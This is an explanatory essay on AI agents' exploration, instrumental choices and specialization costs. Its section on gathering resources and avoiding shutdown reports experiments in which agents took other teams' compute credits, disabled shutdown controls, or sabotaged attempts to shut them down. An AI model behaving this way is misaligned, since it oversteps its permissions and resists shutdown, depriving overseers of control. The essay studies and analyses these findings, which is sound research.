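In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) studied whether models prefer options that lead to more options, which is different from trying many options. They used Little Alchemy 2, a game in which players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine them to discover up to 720 elements. Only 3,452 of 259,560 possible combinations work, so random guessing soon stops being useful. Some elements lead to far more new elements than others. "Human" leads to 83, for example, and "alien" to only one.

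| Player | Elements discovered in 500 tries |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| Human average | 42 |
| o1 | 177 |

OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had an even stronger preference than people did for elements that opened up further combinations. The other models gave this almost no weight and mostly tried elements they had used less. Making their choices more random led them to try more new combinations, but most of those failed.

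Pan and colleagues also looked inside the 70B Llama model. The signal most closely related to how little the model had used an element appeared in layer 2, while the signal for how many possibilities an element opened up appeared only in layer 72. They suggest that the model settles on a choice before it can use the second signal. This may partly explain why reasoning helps, since a model that writes out its thoughts can use the results of its later layers in its next steps.

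The result for o1 is the best evidence here that a capable model will choose options based on what they lead to. But the game rewards players for discovering as many elements as possible, so keeping options open is a good strategy. The result doesn't show that o1 would do the same in a task with a narrower goal.

In a later experiment at MIT, researchers left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated desert island for 30 hours with no assigned goal, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The agents invented challenges for themselves, and six learned to throw a block farther by releasing it mid-jump, which the designers hadn't planned. When the researchers later set tasks on the island, these agents usually beat identical agents that had never been there. Exploring taught them something useful, but the comparison doesn't account for the 30 hours it took.

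### A defect or a sound response to short tasks

Whether an agent should keep exploring depends on how much time it has left to use what it finds. Suppose its best option so far yields 0.7 a round, and an untried option is equally likely to yield anything from 0 to 1. If one try reveals the new option's reward, the agent loses an average of 0.2 in that round by trying it and gains an average of 0.045 in each later round. It should try the new option only if at least five more rounds will follow. If its best option so far yields 0.9, more than 80 rounds have to follow. With only 50 rounds left, the agent should then stop exploring, no matter how many options it hasn't tried.

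*Random Exploration is Random* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) confirmed with data from 1,392 participants that people explore more when they have more choices left to make. Many tests of AI agents are short enough for the number of choices left to matter. In the 20-button version of the button task, Schmied and colleagues found that the two larger Gemma models did better over 50 presses than UCB, which spends many presses on buttons it has rarely tried. UCB would probably have overtaken them in a longer test.

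*When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) uses "premature commitment" only for cases where settling early prevents a useful change of mind. The term applies to an agent that always gives its jobs to the worse of two colleagues, but not to one that stays with the better planet.

Training can make agents more or less likely to keep options open. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 7 billion parameters on bandit problems with five options. Before training, the model chose the best option 63 percent of the time over 300 rounds. Rewarding it for making the same choices as UCB raised this to 86 percent, which was higher than UCB's own rate. But in 6 of 64 runs, the trained model never chose the best option again after round 150, compared with 3 runs for UCB and none for the untrained model.

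In these runs, training improved average results but made a lasting mistake more likely. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the examples. As a run goes on, UCB mostly picks the option with the best average, so a model can imitate it fairly well without learning to explore.

Other rewards make agents explore more. When Schmied and colleagues trained their smallest model on the payoffs it earned, it tried about half of the buttons, up from 40 percent. With a bonus for pressing untried buttons, it tried about 70 percent. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trained agents across several attempts at the same task, so that what they learned in one attempt could help in the next. In Minesweeper, these agents tried a wider variety of moves and succeeded more often than agents with standard training.

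Since training can change how much an agent explores, the early settling seen in these models is poor evidence that more capable agents will commit early. But better exploration wouldn't necessarily keep them flexible, because a capable agent might find the best option sooner and then have less reason to keep looking. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item that someone in a conversation was referring to. Gemini 3 Flash searched persistently and had found the right item in 75 percent of cases by its tenth step. Claude Opus 4.7 found it in 72 percent of cases with very few unnecessary searches. If searches are slow or expensive, stopping early could be the better policy. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) scores agents on how many actions they take compared with people, and it counts the actions they use to discover the rules and goal of an unfamiliar environment.

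### Gathering resources and avoiding shutdown

Other experiments test more directly for the behaviour that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style computer tasks, each with an official procedure and an unofficial shortcut. In one task, an agent short of cloud-computing credits could take another team's. In another, the agent could disable the controls that were about to shut down a training run.

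The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent, and the rate varied with the model and the circumstances. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took it about 17 percent of the time and together accounted for two thirds of the cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route works | 1.9% |
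| The same, but the task is critical | 1.9% |
| Vague rules about the shortcut | 6.7% |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 17.6% |

The difference between useful and useless shortcuts suggests that the models took them as a means to an end, which was usually the task at hand. A review of individual runs confirmed 83 cases in which the agent took a shortcut for the sake of the task, and in 74 of these it had tried the official route first. An agent with a general preference for resources or survival would presumably have taken more shortcuts even when the official route worked.

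Small changes to the instructions also affected what the models did. In a follow-up on three of the tasks with the official route blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding a reminder of the policy cut this to 4, as did adding an approved way to report the problem. In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues reported that models often sabotaged attempts to shut them down during simple maths tasks. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda then found that ambiguous instructions could explain much of this. An agent may resist shutdown because it thinks it has been told to finish the task no matter what.

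Role-play is another possible explanation, since a model cast as a rogue AI in a story may behave badly because the part calls for it. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to avoid this by using ordinary work settings. They found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of the 1,680 runs, but a model could suspect a test without writing it down.

Training to reach goals doesn't seem to increase such behaviour steadily. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at different stages of its training. Each version responded to 76 prompts on subjects such as evading shutdown, and another AI model judged whether the reasoning in each response favoured such behaviour.

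The share of such answers was 25 percent after the first stage of fine-tuning and 38 percent after training on preferred answers. It peaked at 46 percent early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers a program could check. It had dropped to 12 percent by the end.

These percentages are rough. A second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 percent of answers overall and 55 percent at the peak. The average score also fell much less than the share above the cut-off, from 0.30 after the first stage to 0.22 at the end. The test measures what a model writes in reply to a prompt, which may differ from what it would do as an agent with real tools.

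None of these experiments isolates a preference for open options. Shin and Ariely's game with vanishing doors would be a more direct test, because a player loses more by keeping a door open than the room behind it can add. If an agent knew the payoffs and still kept doors open at a loss, neither the task nor poor exploration would explain its behavior. But the agent might be imitating people, since human players made the same mistake.

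### What specialization costs a model

Training a network for a long time can make it worse at learning anything new. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on thousands of tasks in turn, each requiring the network to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early task to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. Researchers call this decline "loss of plasticity." Resetting a few little-used units at a time during training largely prevented it.

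The bandit experiments suggest that language models remain fairly plastic after their initial training, since small ones learned the new task well, though this was only their first new task rather than their 2,000th. Chen and colleagues also found a different problem, forgetting. They trained one model on worked examples of UCB in which every payoff was 0 or 1, and it then made systematic errors when payoffs were negative, even though the arithmetic was simple. The model they rewarded for matching UCB's choices, without showing it the working, did much better.

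These losses are easier to reverse than a factory's. A developer can save a copy of the general model before specializing it and return to that copy later. The retooling cost K in the first worked example is then mainly the cost of retraining. A single agent that keeps learning from its own experience would have no earlier version to return to if nobody saved one.

Specialized models, like specialized chips before them, can also fall behind because general ones improve. In 2023, Bloomberg introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model trained on financial and general text. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, a general model, beat BloombergGPT on most of the financial tasks they compared.

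The bandit experiments are a newer comparison of a narrow tool with general models. UCB is only a few lines of code and takes almost no computing power to run. In Chen and colleagues' test with fixed payoffs, it chose the best option 81 percent of the time, against 63 percent for the untrained language model. When payoffs drifted in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, UCB's assumption of fixed payoffs no longer held, and the best reasoning models beat it. A version of UCB designed for changing payoffs might have done better.

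Specialized training can also make up for a smaller model. Given room for longer reasoning, Schmied and colleagues' trained model with 2 billion parameters did about as well as their trained model with 9 billion. Whether that saves money depends on volume. If specializing a small model costs $20,000 and saves one cent per query compared with a large general model, it pays for itself after 2 million queries. A firm with a million queries a month would get there in two months, and a firm with 100,000 a month would take 20. If a better and cheaper general model arrives after a year, only the busier firm will have recovered its money. Either firm may be able to reuse its training examples on the new model, which would make specializing again cheaper.
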